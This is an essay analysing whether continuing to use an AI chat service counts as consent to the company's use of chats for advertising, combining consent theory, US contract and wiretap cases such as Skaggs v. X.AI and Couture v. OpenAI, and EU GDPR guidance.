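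A presumption of consent would be valuable to an AI company, which could assume that users who stay have agreed and leave them to show that they haven't. But the presumption is reasonable only if most people who carry on do agree, and organ donation gives a reason to doubt that. Di Nucci, in *Consent ain't anything*, cites a study comparing countries where people have to sign up as donors with countries where they count as donors unless they object. The highest rate in the sign-up countries was 27.5%, in the Netherlands, while in Sweden, which had the lowest rate of the other countries, 85.9% had not objected. Countries differ in many ways, but it is hard to believe that Swedes were three times as willing to donate their organs. Many of those who hadn't objected had probably not made a decision at all.

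Ruth's company could also check its presumption fairly easily. It knows how many users opened the page with the switch, and it could ask a sample of the rest whether they understood the banner and agreed with it.

### In the mind or in the message

Alexander and colleagues hold that consent is only a state of mind, while *Permissive consent* maintains that it must also be expressed. This dispute underlies the argument about intention. Renzo (2022) writes in *Defective Normative Powers* that both sides have recently argued mainly by comparing consent with other acts that change people's rights.

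Tom Dougherty compares consent with promising, since a promise creates a duty and consent removes one. Nobody can make a promise silently, so he expects nobody can consent silently either. Larry Alexander and Kim Ferzan compare consent with abandoning property, which they think an owner can do just by deciding to. Renzo objects that both comparisons assume what they are supposed to prove, because we would already have to know whether consent works more like promising or abandonment.

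Renzo prefers to ask what consent is for. It lets people control what others may do to them, but it also protects the recipient, who has a strong interest in knowing whether he is about to wrong somebody. Renzo concludes that full consent requires the person giving it to have the right state of mind and the recipient to be sensitive to that state of mind. Without that sensitivity, the consent is defective. It still changes what the recipient may do, but he may owe the other person an apology, compensation or at least an explanation.

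Suppose Ben reads the same banner as Ruth, thinks "that's fine, they can have it", and types his next question. In Alexander's view, Ben has consented and Ruth hasn't. But the company analyses both chats in the same way, and would have done so whatever either of them thought. If Renzo is right, this makes even Ben's consent defective, and the company owes him something for ignoring it. *Consent, uptake, and wronging* (2025) goes further and argues that consent gives permission only if the recipient recognises that it has been given. By that standard, a company that uses everyone's chats by default wrongs Ben as well as Ruth.

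Bolinger (2019) offers the theory most helpful to companies in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*. She argues that if consent depended on hidden intentions, people who need permission and cannot read minds would risk wronging others even when they had been careful, and many worthwhile dealings would become too risky. She concludes that behaviour that communicates consent must ordinarily be enough, and that an intention to consent isn't strictly necessary. A company with hundreds of millions of users can reasonably say that it needs such a rule.

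But Bolinger argues that the same reasoning firmly limits which behaviour can count as communicating consent. As with Meta's users, a message looks the same whether or not the sender accepts the terms, so sending one doesn't by itself communicate acceptance. The company would first have to establish that sending a message means accepting the terms, in a way that users could be expected to notice.

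Users who don't know that a company treats their messages as consent make the same kind of mistake as Ezra, a man in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018). Daria thinks she is asking Ezra whether she may kiss him, but he thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough, and he says yes. The paper denies that his answer is "even a token" of consent to the kiss, because he was doing something else. For users, a more visible notice is the obvious way to prevent this mistake.

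### Two notices for Ruth

We can use Simmons's conditions to work out how much better the notice would have to be. In the first hypothetical case, instead of the November banner, the company shows Ruth only a line of pale grey text at the foot of the page that reads, "By using this service, you accept our updated terms."

The first condition fails because she would probably never have noticed the line, so she would not have known that her consent was in question. The second fails because the text gives no period for objecting and no way to do it. Nor does it make clear when it would be too late to object. The company would count her first message after the update as acceptance, so she would lose the chance to object before she knew she had it.

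The last two conditions are less of a problem. Ruth can easily stop using the agent by closing a window, although the company could not tell that she was objecting, because people stop using apps for all sorts of reasons. Leaving would be annoying but not terrible. She would lose the agent's eight months of memory and have to get used to another one, though people who depend on an agent for company may have much more to lose. The footer fails to secure Ruth's consent mainly because she doesn't know that there is anything to object to.

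The banner she saw does only slightly better. She read that the company was using chats for ads, so she knew the most important fact. The switch she needed was free and easy to use, but she didn't know it existed, and the company neither asked her to decide nor gave her a date.

Now imagine that the company had done everything it could. On 1 November, before Ruth can type, the company tells her in a full-screen message that it would like to use her chats, including old ones and those about her health, to choose which ads she sees. It will assume she agrees unless she objects by 30 November. The message has a large button labelled "I object", and anyone who presses it keeps the service unchanged. A reminder appears a few days before the deadline. Ruth reads the message, understands it, decides she doesn't mind and does nothing.

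All five conditions now hold, so Ruth has consented by Simmons's standard. Designers can give her a clear period, a known deadline and an easy way to refuse without penalty. They can also make it very likely that she sees the question.

But design can't guarantee that Ruth takes the message in. She might have closed it as quickly as she closed the banner, and the company would have recorded the same thing. It could find out by making her press a button before going on, but then it might as well offer her "yes" and "no" and get express consent instead of relying on her silence. The company also can't decide for her how a choice she made calmly on 1 November applies to a frightened message she sends in the middle of the night weeks later.

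If Ruth consents under the improved notice, she does so by not objecting before 30 November, and the messages she sends during the month make no difference. She would have consented just as much if she had read the notice and then gone on holiday without her phone. Her messages are at most evidence that she opened the app and had a chance to see the question.

The company could make sending a message the way to agree by changing the wording to "If you send a message after 30 November, you agree." Simmons accepts that almost any act can express consent if the right conventions are in place. But if Ruth could refuse only by no longer sending messages, her next message would show only that she wanted an answer. If she could press "I object" and keep talking, the company could more reasonably take messages sent without pressing it as consent, because she would have chosen between two available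 options.

### The case for the companies

Simmons's hardest objection to consent through residence doesn't apply to apps, which helps the case that carrying on is consent. In Plato's *Crito*, the Laws of Athens tell Socrates that any adult who disliked the way the city was run could have taken his property and left, and that by staying he agreed to obey. Simmons finds this more plausible than Locke's version, because Athens had at least offered a choice. The philosopher Joseph Tussman thought that such a choice would be enough, and that an unpleasant alternative does not make a deliberate decision involuntary. Simmons doubts it, because what people value most is their home, family and friends, and they can't take these with them. Someone who leaves an AI agent keeps all of them, so an app may be able to offer a choice that a state can't.

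For Simmons, users can consent to something without liking it. If private reluctance were enough to cancel consent, people could take the benefits of any arrangement and later reject its burdens.

Di Nucci defends a position very close to the companies'. He argues that the absence of dissent is enough for consent, provided that people have access to dissent and know what they reasonably need to know. Consent, in his view, is neither an attitude nor an action. His first example is the terms of use that banks, phone companies and social networks keep changing. Most of us ignore the changes because we don't care about them, but he thinks we still consent to them. Ignoring them isn't irrational, since anyone who tried to read all the terms would have no time left to use the services. Chomanski and Lauwaert also conclude that online consent is valid, with some caveats, but they have in mind people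 who actively indicate that they agree to the terms, for example by clicking a button.

Di Nucci's view fits how people actually live. We leave a great many things to others, and approving each one would be exhausting. But the view depends on people being told the details they might object to, as another of his examples shows. A parent is lying on the sofa watching football while a teenage daughter gets ready to go out. The parent half hears where she is going and with whom, and forms no opinion, but would certainly object to hearing the wrong thing. Di Nucci counts this as consent, which is convincing because the parent would have heard any alarming detail. Ruth's banner did not mention her health, her old chats or the switch, so she never saw the details most likely to make her object. The full notice of 1 November would have shown her those details, and Di Nucci would then have good grounds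 for saying that she consented even if she had given it little thought.

The most familiar comparison is with a game, such as checkers, the example used in Pomona College's *Locke and Hume on consent*, a set of notes for a philosophy class. By playing, you tacitly consent to the rules, even if you aren't thinking about agreeing to them. Users of a free AI agent could be said to consent in the same way. It is common knowledge that free services usually rely on advertising, and a person who uses the service but rejects the ads is like a player who wants to move her own pieces but not let her opponent move his.

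The comparison works well for rules the activity needs, such as taking turns in checkers or letting an AI agent process a question. It works less well for advertising, since an agent can answer questions without ads, as ChatGPT did for more than three years. People playing checkers also know the rules before they start, and the same rules apply to both players.

Ruth started talking to the agent in March, and the company changed the rules in November. Players in a game sometimes accept a new rule halfway through. If a player hears the proposal, could reject it and keep playing, and says nothing, the others may fairly assume that she accepts it. Tussman would say that she may still be agreeing when she stays, even if her only alternative is to leave the game. But she has to know that the others will take her next move as a yes.

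## When do American courts treat use as agreement?

Under American contract law, a user's next message can count as agreement even if she doesn't know the company will take it that way. The company can also hold her to terms she never saw, provided it displayed them where a reasonable person would have noticed them. Wiretap law, which restricts listening to and recording other people's conversations, has a different rule for people who keep talking after a warning, and that rule fits AI agents more closely.

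When a company brings up its terms in court, it usually wants to enforce one clause, such as an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator and often stops customers from suing as a group, or a forum clause, which sets where they must sue. Judges have therefore often decided whether using a website means accepting its terms, but mostly without asking whether the user agreed to how the company used her data.

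### Browsewrap, sign-in wrap and clickwrap

Lawyers sort online terms by how users accept them. With *clickwrap*, a user must tick a box or press a button that says "I agree", and courts routinely enforce the terms even if the user hasn't read them. *Browsewrap* terms are written to bind anyone who merely uses the site and are usually linked at the foot of the page. Courts rarely enforce them against people who didn't know about them. A *sign-in wrap* falls between the two. The user takes some other action, such as creating an account or sending a message, and a notice on the screen says that doing so means accepting the linked terms.

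*Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an early case that shaped this area, was itself about privacy. People who had downloaded a free program called SmartDownload accused Netscape of using it to monitor what they downloaded. Netscape argued that the arbitration clause in its licence bound them. But users would have seen the invitation to review the licence only if they had scrolled down past the "Download" button, and there was no notice near the button that pressing it meant accepting a contract. The federal appeals court in New York, in an opinion by Sonia Sotomayor, refused to enforce the clause because the users had agreed only to download the program.

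An easily visible link to the terms may not be enough either. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the retailer had cancelled a man's order for two discounted tablets. Its "Terms of Use" link appeared on every page, near the buttons he pressed to check out. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to hold him to the terms, because he hadn't known about them and no notice said that buying something meant accepting them.

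*Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022) set out the test that courts in those states now apply. If a user doesn't actually know about a website's terms, they bind her only if the site gives her reasonably conspicuous notice of them and she then does something that unambiguously shows assent. The websites in *Berman* failed both parts of the test because they printed "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions" in tiny grey type and never said that pressing "continue" would count as agreeing.

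Three years later, in *Chabolla v. ClassPass*, the same court applied the test strictly to a sign-in wrap. A woman had signed up for a trial subscription to fitness classes through a series of screens. On one, the notice was faint and too far from the button. Another had a notice that she would accept the terms by "signing up", but its button was labeled "Continue", so she could reasonably have wondered whether pressing it counted as signing up. One judge dissented, worried that websites would no longer know what kind of notice was good enough.

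The test resembles Bolinger's theory that behaviour can communicate consent whatever the person privately intends, as long as the other side has first made clear what the behaviour means. Judges look at screenshots to check whether the other side did so.

### Skaggs v. X.AI

Austin Skaggs, who lives in California, created an account with xAI's agent Grok in September 2025 and asked it about his finances, investments and health. In May 2026 he sued on behalf of Grok's American users, alleging that xAI had disclosed their private information to third parties. xAI asked the court to move the case to Texas, where its terms say users must sue. PPC Land reports that Skaggs argued only that he had never had notice of this clause, not that it was unfair. On 13 August 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman agreed that he had not had notice.

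According to xAI, Skaggs accepted the terms when he signed up and again each time he entered a query, most recently in May 2026. The chat screen displayed the notice "By messaging Grok, you agree to our Terms and Privacy Policy." This is a very pure form of the argument that continued use is agreement.

Skaggs replied that the chat screen was a browsewrap, but Freeman disagreed. The notice tied acceptance to sending a message, so a visitor who opened the page and left without typing would not have agreed to the terms. That made the screen a sign-in wrap. The classification helped xAI because it means sending a message to an AI agent can, in principle, form a contract.

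The way Skaggs used Grok also helped the company. Courts consider the context of a transaction, because people expect terms when they open a bank account but not when they glance at a web page. Grok doesn't require an account, yet Skaggs made one, came back repeatedly through 2025 and 2026, and told it sensitive things. Freeman thought a reasonable person in Skaggs's position would expect a continuing relationship with terms attached. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed* ("TOS" stands for terms of service) takes a harder line, saying that anyone who chooses to use Grok extensively should beware.

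Counting sensitive questions in the company's favour is odd. A person who tells an agent about his health may well expect rules to apply, but he is most likely to expect a rule that the company will keep the information to itself. His repeated use is evidence that he expected some terms, but it is very little evidence of which ones.

xAI lost because of where it had put the words. The company told the court that the notice was directly beneath the box where users type. Freeman called this "patently untrue" and wrote that "Nothing is directly beneath the query box except a lot of empty space." The box was in the top third of the page and the notice at the very bottom, with nothing in between to draw anyone's eye downwards. Nor had xAI underlined the links, which differed from the surrounding text only in being white instead of light grey.

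The sign-up page had a similar fault. It had four buttons for joining through X, email, Apple or Google. The line "Already have an account? Sign in" appeared below them, followed by a gap and then, in grey, "By continuing, you agree to xAI's Terms of Service and Privacy Policy." Freeman reasoned that someone creating an account would stop reading at the line for people who already had one. These links were at least underlined, but they were white, like the page's heading, and Google's logo was the only colourful thing on the screen.

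Moving the notice up and giving the links a distinct colour might have changed the result. Rob Freund, a lawyer who advises brands, said a compulsory checkbox would have avoided the dispute. He added that businesses that reject a checkbox because it might put customers off can't expect the same protection from a less noticeable method. If checkboxes do put people off, some people who use a service without one may not agree to its terms, though others may just dislike the extra step.

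Freeman decided only whether the forum clause bound Skaggs, not whether xAI had passed on his chats or whether he had consented to that. Her reasoning still matters for data use, because the same notice linked to the privacy policy, and a company that can't show that a user had notice of one document will struggle to show that he had notice of the other. But if xAI had put the same words in blue just under the box, Skaggs might have lost, even though he would have known no more about what happened to his chats.

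Courts had in fact enforced similar clauses for X and xAI. The company cited five rulings from October 2025 to June 2026, and Freeman distinguished each one:

- In *Eliza Labs v. X*, a suit over AI agents that MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* also covers, the plaintiffs conceded that they had seen the terms. So did the plaintiff in *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*.
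- In *Taddeo-Waite v. X*, the links were blue and stood between the sign-up buttons. The plaintiff had also bought a premium subscription by pressing "Subscribe & Pay", and Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Twitter’s TOS Formation Upheld* (2025) describes a second notice directly beneath that button, with its link in bold and underlined.
- *Doe v. X* had the same features, and X had also displayed a banner about its updated terms for a month, while the press reported on them.
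- *Williams v. X* didn't discuss whether the parties had formed a contract.

ChatGPT uses a notice much like Grok's. *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, an article from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quotes a line at the bottom of ChatGPT's home page stating that by messaging the chatbot "you agree to our Terms and have read our Privacy Policy." Sending a message can count as agreeing to the terms if the notice is clear enough, but it doesn't mean the person has read the privacy policy.

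Ruth also joined through a sign-in wrap. Its notice was clearer than xAI's because it was right below the button and used the same word as the button. A court could well hold her to those terms, including the clause on later changes, depending on the size and colour of the type. That would not settle whether unread terms can bind someone morally.

### When the company changes the terms

Under ordinary contract law, one side can't rewrite an agreement alone. A proposed change is an offer, and the other side has to accept it. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company posted new terms on its website, including extra charges and an arbitration clause. A customer who knew nothing about them kept using the service for four years. The Ninth Circuit held that his continued use didn't count as accepting the changes, because people have no duty to keep checking whether the other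 side has changed their contract.

Companies try to get around this with a change clause, in which the customer agrees at the start that continued use will count as acceptance. *Trimble v. Entrata*, which the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states decided two days before *Skaggs*, shows how such a clause can backfire.

Kaitlyn Trimble paid her rent through Entrata's website ResidentPortal and objected to its fee. To pay, she had to tick a box agreeing to the terms, the kind of acceptance courts favor most. But under the terms, each visit also bound the visitor to whatever version was in force that day. Entrata could change the terms without notice, and users could check for changes only by visiting the site, which meant accepting them before reading them. Thacker (2026), in *Kaitlyn Trimble v. Entrata, Inc*, wrote for two of the three judges that staying away from the site was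 "no choice at all" for a tenant with rent to pay.

The court concluded that Entrata's promise to arbitrate was illusory, because a party that can escape its obligations whenever it likes has promised nothing. Maryland law requires each side of a contract to give something, so the arbitration clause failed even though the box had been ticked. The grey footer in Ruth's first hypothetical case would have the same circular structure.

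Courts in other states may not follow the decision. The same court had reached a similar result in 2025 in *Johnson v. Continental Finance*, a credit card case. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fourth Circuit Finds Unilateral Change in Terms Provision Rendered the Arbitration Agreement* (2025) explains that the judges stressed they were applying Maryland law and that other states could adopt or reject Maryland's approach. Ohio courts could therefore treat Ruth's change clause more favorably. Her company would also point out that, unlike Entrata, it showed her a banner before she typed again, though the banner didn't mention that the terms had changed.

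xAI has relied on a slightly stronger sign of acceptance in another case. Four people sued it in San José over sexualised images that Grok had made of them. In KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), the company's argument is that the three who use X each clicked "Got it" on an update notice, twice, and then kept using their accounts through June, which the terms treat as consent. The plaintiffs' lawyers answered that xAI had produced no screenshots of the sign-up screens and couldn't say who had seen which. One plaintiff joined in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later versions.

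Clicking "Got it" is better evidence of agreement than silence, because it shows that a person at least dealt with the notice. It is still ambiguous, because "Got it" ordinarily means "I understand", and someone can understand a change while disliking it. Under *Berman*, the company would have a stronger argument if the notice had said that clicking, or carrying on, would count as agreement. Judge P. Casey Pitts had apparently not ruled on the argument by early December 2026. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that courts are "inconsistent on this issue" and that the details of the screen "matter a ton."

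Large companies evidently still trust continued use to count as agreement. On 14 August 2026, the day after the *Skaggs* ruling, Amazon brought back mandatory arbitration in its terms for shoppers. PPC Land reports that Amazon treats continued use as acceptance and provided no button to acknowledge the change.

Even when a change clause is valid under contract law, it may not protect a company from regulators. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission warned AI companies that loosening their practices for data they have already collected, such as by sharing it or training AI on it, may be unfair or deceptive if they tell people only through a surreptitious, retroactive amendment to their terms. The agency cited cases it had already brought. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, of renting out customers' details after promising not to and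 then rewriting its privacy policy to allow it. In 2023 it accused the genetic testing company Vitagene of applying a looser sharing policy to people who had already handed over their data.

The warning was guidance and created no new rule. A banner above the text box is hardly surreptitious, but Ruth's company also applied its change to old chats. If its March policy had promised not to use those chats for advertising, the FTC could object to that part of the change no matter how many messages she sent afterwards.

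California's consumer privacy law goes further, with a definition of consent that closely fits Ruth's situation. Accepting broad terms of use that mix data practices with unrelated matters doesn't count as consent, and neither does closing a piece of content. However, the definition applies only where the statute requires consent, and for many uses of data it gives people a right to opt out instead. The law also protects only Californians, so it wouldn't help someone in Ohio.

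### Staying on a recorded line

A company that can't prove a user agreed to a contract hasn't necessarily broken the law by using that person's chats. No general federal law requires companies to ask permission before they use customers' data, so a user who objects has to find a specific law that forbids what the company did. Many recent suits over AI agents rely on wiretap laws, some of which allow fixed damages without proof of financial loss, such as $5,000 per violation in California.

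These laws differ in whose consent they require. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows a conversation to be recorded or intercepted if one party agrees, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Ohio follows the same basic rule. California requires the consent of everyone taking part.

If a bank plays the message "this call is recorded" and the customer goes on to ask about her mortgage, she has given implied consent to the recording.

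*Griggs-Ryan v. Smith* (1990) is a standard authority on when use counts as agreement. Beulah Smith, who ran a campground in Maine, began recording her telephone after a series of obscene calls. She repeatedly told a tenant, Gerald Griggs-Ryan, that she was recording all incoming calls. He took a call on her line anyway, she recorded it, and he sued. The federal appeals court in Boston held that he had consented. It said that implied consent under the Wiretap Act is "consent in fact", which a court infers from circumstances showing that the person knowingly agreed.

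California's Supreme Court accepted the same idea under the state's stricter law in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006). Brokers in Atlanta had recorded calls with clients in California without telling them. The court held that California's rule protected the clients, but added that a business can comply by announcing the recording at the start of the call. A caller who objects can then decline to continue.

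American law recognises continuing to talk as consent, even in a state that requires everyone's agreement. It also treats hanging up as a sufficient way to refuse, although a person who badly needs the call may not be free to hang up.

A recorded phone line gives people much better notice than most websites do, because the caller hears that the call is being recorded before she says anything. Contract law will bind a user who should have noticed the terms, while *Griggs-Ryan* requires that the person actually knew about the recording. If a caller missed the warning because she had put the phone down to find a pen, the warning would be poor evidence that she consented, even if it played clearly.

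Companies can more easily show consent to the storage of written messages, because everyone knows that a computer has to save them. In *State v. Townsend* (2002), a man in Washington, another state that requires everyone's consent, had sent emails and instant messages to a detective posing as a thirteen-year-old girl. The state's Supreme Court held that he had impliedly consented to the recording of his messages by using these services. By the same reasoning, Ruth consented to her company storing her question about sleep when she pressed send, whether or not a banner told her it would be stored.

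Consent to a recording doesn't settle what anyone may do with it. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), an employer had told its telephone sales staff that it would monitor their sales calls but would listen to personal calls only long enough to identify them as personal. A supervisor then listened to an employee and a friend discuss the employee's job interview elsewhere. The appeals court held that the employee had consented only to the policy as described, which didn't cover the contents of a personal call.

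In 2013, Judge Lucy Koh let a case over Gmail's automated scanning of emails go forward. Google's terms told users that it might screen messages for objectionable content, but Koh reasoned that people who accepted this hadn't necessarily accepted scanning to build profiles of them or choose their ads. She also refused to find that people had agreed to whatever Google did with their emails just by writing to Gmail addresses.

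Her next major ruling, in 2014, favoured Google. She refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class because implied consent depends on what each person knew, and some users might have learned about the scanning from Google's pages or the news. Judging consent by what each person actually knew is fairer to the individual user, but it makes it hard for millions of people with small claims to sue together.

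AI has also made these questions more pressing for phone calls. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, a woman phoned a Domino's restaurant in California to order pizza and gave her name, address and card details. She alleged that ConverseNow, which supplies AI voice assistants to restaurants, had intercepted and recorded the call without her consent. In August 2025 Judge Susan Illston let the suit proceed.

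ConverseNow's main defence was that it had acted only as the restaurant's tool. A business can't eavesdrop on its own conversation, and a tool it uses to record one doesn't count as a third party. But Taylor alleged that ConverseNow could use the calls to improve its own products, and Judge Illston found that enough to treat it as a separate listener at this stage. Taylor carried on with her order because she thought she was dealing with Domino's, so it would be strange to treat that as permission for a company she had never heard of to listen in.

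Other judges have taken the same approach. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a case in which callers accused Invoca, a call analytics company, of spotting phrases, analysing conversations with AI and detecting callers' feelings without disclosing any of it. The court found the allegations sufficient because Invoca could use the data for its own purposes and allegedly did. A warning that a call "may be recorded for quality purposes" would not obviously cover software that judges a caller's mood. In January 2026, however, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim under the federal Act against the dental company Heartland Dental and its call provider, RingCentral.

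### ChatGPT prompts and the Meta Pixel

In *Couture v. OpenAI*, the companies' argument about continued use arises directly under wiretap law. Amargo Couture, of San Diego, used ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026 for questions about her health and finances. In May 2026 she sued OpenAI on behalf of everyone in the United States who had entered queries on the ChatGPT website. Her lawyers' *Class Action Complaint* (Bursor & Fisher, 2026) alleges that OpenAI built tools from Meta and Google into the site and so disclosed users' private information to both companies.

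One of the tools was the Meta Pixel, a piece of code that website owners add to their pages to measure and target advertising. According to the complaint, when someone opens a page or takes an action on it, the code makes her browser send a second message to Meta at the same moment, without showing her anything. If she is logged in to Facebook in that browser, the message includes a cookie with her Facebook ID, which leads to her profile and name. These are allegations, and OpenAI describes such tools as ubiquitous analytics and marketing technology, not eavesdropping devices.

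In July, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Couture had consented by accepting the privacy policy when she created her account and then entering prompts (Shopifreaks, *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user’s privacy suit*, 2026). Couture then added some of OpenAI's own marketing to her complaint. She quoted a company report that called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" with 40 million users a day, and argued that OpenAI encourages people to tell ChatGPT what they would otherwise tell only a doctor or close friend (Shopifreaks, *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit*, 2026).

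On 19 August OpenAI moved to dismiss the amended complaint too. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes its argument that its terms and policy "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. OpenAI added that the policy makes no exception for questions about health or budgeting. MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued Couture had agreed to Facebook's and Google's terms, which describe how those companies collect data. Judge Marilyn Huff tentatively set a hearing for 2 November. No ruling seems to have become public by early December 2026.

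The argument is similar to the one about recorded calls in that OpenAI gave a warning and Couture kept talking. But if she accepted the policy without reading it, she resembles a caller who received the warning in a booklet when she opened her account. Her later prompts, like the messages of Meta's users, add little to that acceptance.

Courts don't always require actual knowledge when a user has accepted written terms. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), a case about data from the Chrome browser, the Ninth Circuit told judges to ask whether a reasonable user who read the company's disclosures would understand that she was consenting to the particular practice. OpenAI states in its policy that prompts may go to vendors and service providers. A business would probably count an analytics provider as a vendor, but an ordinary reader might think of a firm that stores data or answers support requests,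 and be surprised that the term included an advertising company. Christakis criticised AI companies for using this kind of vague category.

Two rulings from the same federal court in northern California suggest how the case could go. In April 2026, a judge dismissed *Timothee v. Meta Platforms*, a suit by people who had used food banks' websites. They said a tracking pixel on the sites sent Meta their addresses, their intention to get food assistance and, for some, details of hardship or disability. According to Inside Class Actions, the judge found consent in Meta's own policies, which "explicitly notify" users that it receives information about their activity on other websites and uses it for advertising.

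This is a broad kind of consent. In the judge's view, people who accepted Meta's policies had agreed to what Meta would later receive from a food bank, even if they weren't thinking about Meta when they looked for food. OpenAI makes the same kind of argument from Facebook's terms. But the judge in the Meta case also found that the plaintiffs hadn't plausibly alleged that Meta received any sensitive information, and she relied on this when she rejected their claim that they had not consented. She allowed them to amend their complaint, so the ruling may not have settled even that case.

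In June, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reached a different result in Jonathan Lynch's suit against the online pharmacy Express Scripts. Bloomberg Law's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026) reports that she found Lynch had sufficiently alleged that the pharmacy's use of the pixel let Meta collect health-related information without consent. Mealey's *Judge Partly Denies Online Pharmacy's Motion To Dismiss Wiretap, CIPA Claims* (2026), on what appears to be the same ruling, adds that, where health information was concerned, she refused to dismiss either wiretap claim on the ground of consent.

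The judges were deciding whether each complaint could proceed, and neither had heard evidence about what the users understood. Still, the rulings are reasonably consistent. A general policy may cover ordinary browsing, but a judge is less willing to assume that it covers health information. Couture's case falls between the two. Like Lynch, she says she disclosed health information, but to a general-purpose agent rather than a pharmacy, and OpenAI will argue that its policy covered every subject. If courts treat prompts about health like dealings with a pharmacy, continuing to type will be weak evidence that users consented to the use of the messages they care about most.

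A newer case raises the same issue about human review of chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users accused OpenAI in September 2026 of misleading them about their privacy. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. If the allegations are true, a court may have to decide whether users who knew that OpenAI stored their chats also agreed to let a contractor read them.

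Wiretap law would probably not help Ruth much. The company that runs her agent was a party to the conversation, so it didn't intercept her message by analysing it for ads on its own systems. Even if it had sent her words to Meta as she typed them, the one-party rule that applies in Ohio might have let the company give the consent itself, unless it had acted in order to commit a crime or civil wrong. A court there could therefore dismiss her claim without deciding whether she had agreed.

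## Why does European law reject consent by continued use?

An American court may hold Ruth to terms she never noticed, as long as a reasonable person would have noticed them. If she lives in Lyon, the AI company can't rely on that rule. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, continuing to use a service doesn't count as consent to the use of personal data, however visible the notice. The company may still be able to use her chats, because consent is only one of six legal bases for using personal data, and AI companies often choose another.

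### The definition

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action". The fullest official explanation of this definition is *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators who enforce the law. The guidelines don't bind courts, but a company that ignores them risks enforcement by its own regulator.

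*Freely given* means that the person can refuse without suffering for it. The EDPB gives the example of a photo-editing app that won't work unless users let it track their location and use the data for advertising. Editing a photo requires neither, so people who agree in order to use the app haven't agreed freely. The company has to offer an equivalent service itself and can't argue that users could have gone to a competitor. Meta let people keep their AI chats out of its advertising only if they didn't use its AI, a rule that would be hard to defend on this test.

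*Specific* consent covers only the purpose a person agreed to. In another of the EDPB's examples, a cable TV company has its subscribers' consent to suggest films based on what they watch. If it later wants to let other firms target ads using those viewing habits, it has to ask again. Ruth's company made almost the same change when it began choosing ads based on chats she had written to get help with letters and recipes. A company that wants to use chats for both ads and training also has to ask about each separately.

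Consent is *informed* only if the person knows at least who is asking, what they want the data for, what kind of data it is, and that she can withdraw her consent. The EDPB accepts consent even if the first screen leaves out how to reach the company's data protection officer, but the company may not bury the essential facts in its general terms. Ruth's banner told her the purpose but didn't mention withdrawal.

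The most important requirement for continued use is that consent be *unambiguous*. Recital 32, an explanatory passage at the start of the regulation, lists ticking a box and choosing technical settings as ways to agree. It also accepts other conduct that "clearly indicates in this context" that the person agrees, so European law can allow consent to be inferred from conduct. But it excludes silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. The EDPB (2026) restated this position in an April summary.

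Under Article 7, if a company asks for consent in a document that also deals with other matters, the request must stand out. The company must let the person withdraw at any time, as easily as she agreed. The EDPB gives the example of a festival that breaks this rule by collecting consent to marketing with one click but making people phone a call centre in business hours to withdraw it. The company must also be able to show that the person consented. The EDPB suggests keeping a record of the session and a copy of what the person saw, since showing that the website was set up correctly isn't enough. xAI's opponents in San José say that it has no screenshots of its sign-up screens, which in Europe could be enough to defeat a claim of consent.

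### Scrolling, waving and typing

According to the EDPB, a company can't infer agreement from someone "merely continuing the ordinary use of a website", and scrolling or swiping through a page "will not under any circumstances" be enough. The EDPB reasons that the company can't reliably tell a scroll meant as consent from any other scroll, and can't easily make withdrawing consent as simple as scrolling.

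An AI company could argue that the reasoning about scrolling doesn't apply to sending a message, because people scroll absent-mindedly but compose a message and decide to send it. It could also point out that the EDPB accepts some unusual gestures as consent, including waving at a smart camera and turning a phone in a figure of eight, provided the person has clear information about what the gesture means. It isn't obvious why sending a message couldn't also count as consent.

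People have no reason to turn a phone in a figure of eight other than to consent, whereas they send messages to get answers. Even with a clear notice, sending a message wouldn't be an unambiguous sign of consent if the only way to refuse was to stop sending them.

The main objection to treating messages as consent is that they are an ambiguous sign of it. The argument about withdrawal is weaker for messages than for scrolling, because the EDPB doesn't require people to withdraw by the same action they used to agree. A company could treat messages as consent and provide a one-tap switch to cancel it.

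An AI agent is unusually well placed to ask for consent properly. It could ask Ruth a separate question in the chat, such as whether the company may use her conversations to choose ads, and keep helping her whatever she answered. If she understood the question and typed "yes", she would have given a statement, which is the clearest form of consent. Under European law, typing can be consent when the words are about what the person is agreeing to.

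The rule is hardest to defend for the full-screen notice that would have met all of Simmons's conditions. Under the GDPR, Ruth wouldn't have consented by not pressing the "I object" button, even if she understood the notice and didn't mind, because the EDPB rejects any arrangement in which people must act to avoid consenting.

So the law refuses to recognise some real consent. This makes sense as a rule of evidence, much as courts usually refuse to enforce an unsigned will even if it records what the dead person wanted. A company can avoid the problem by offering a "yes" button, but the EDPB admits that people receive so many requests that they suffer "click fatigue" and stop reading them. A "yes" from a tired user may therefore be little better than silence as evidence of consent.

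### Three cases in Luxembourg

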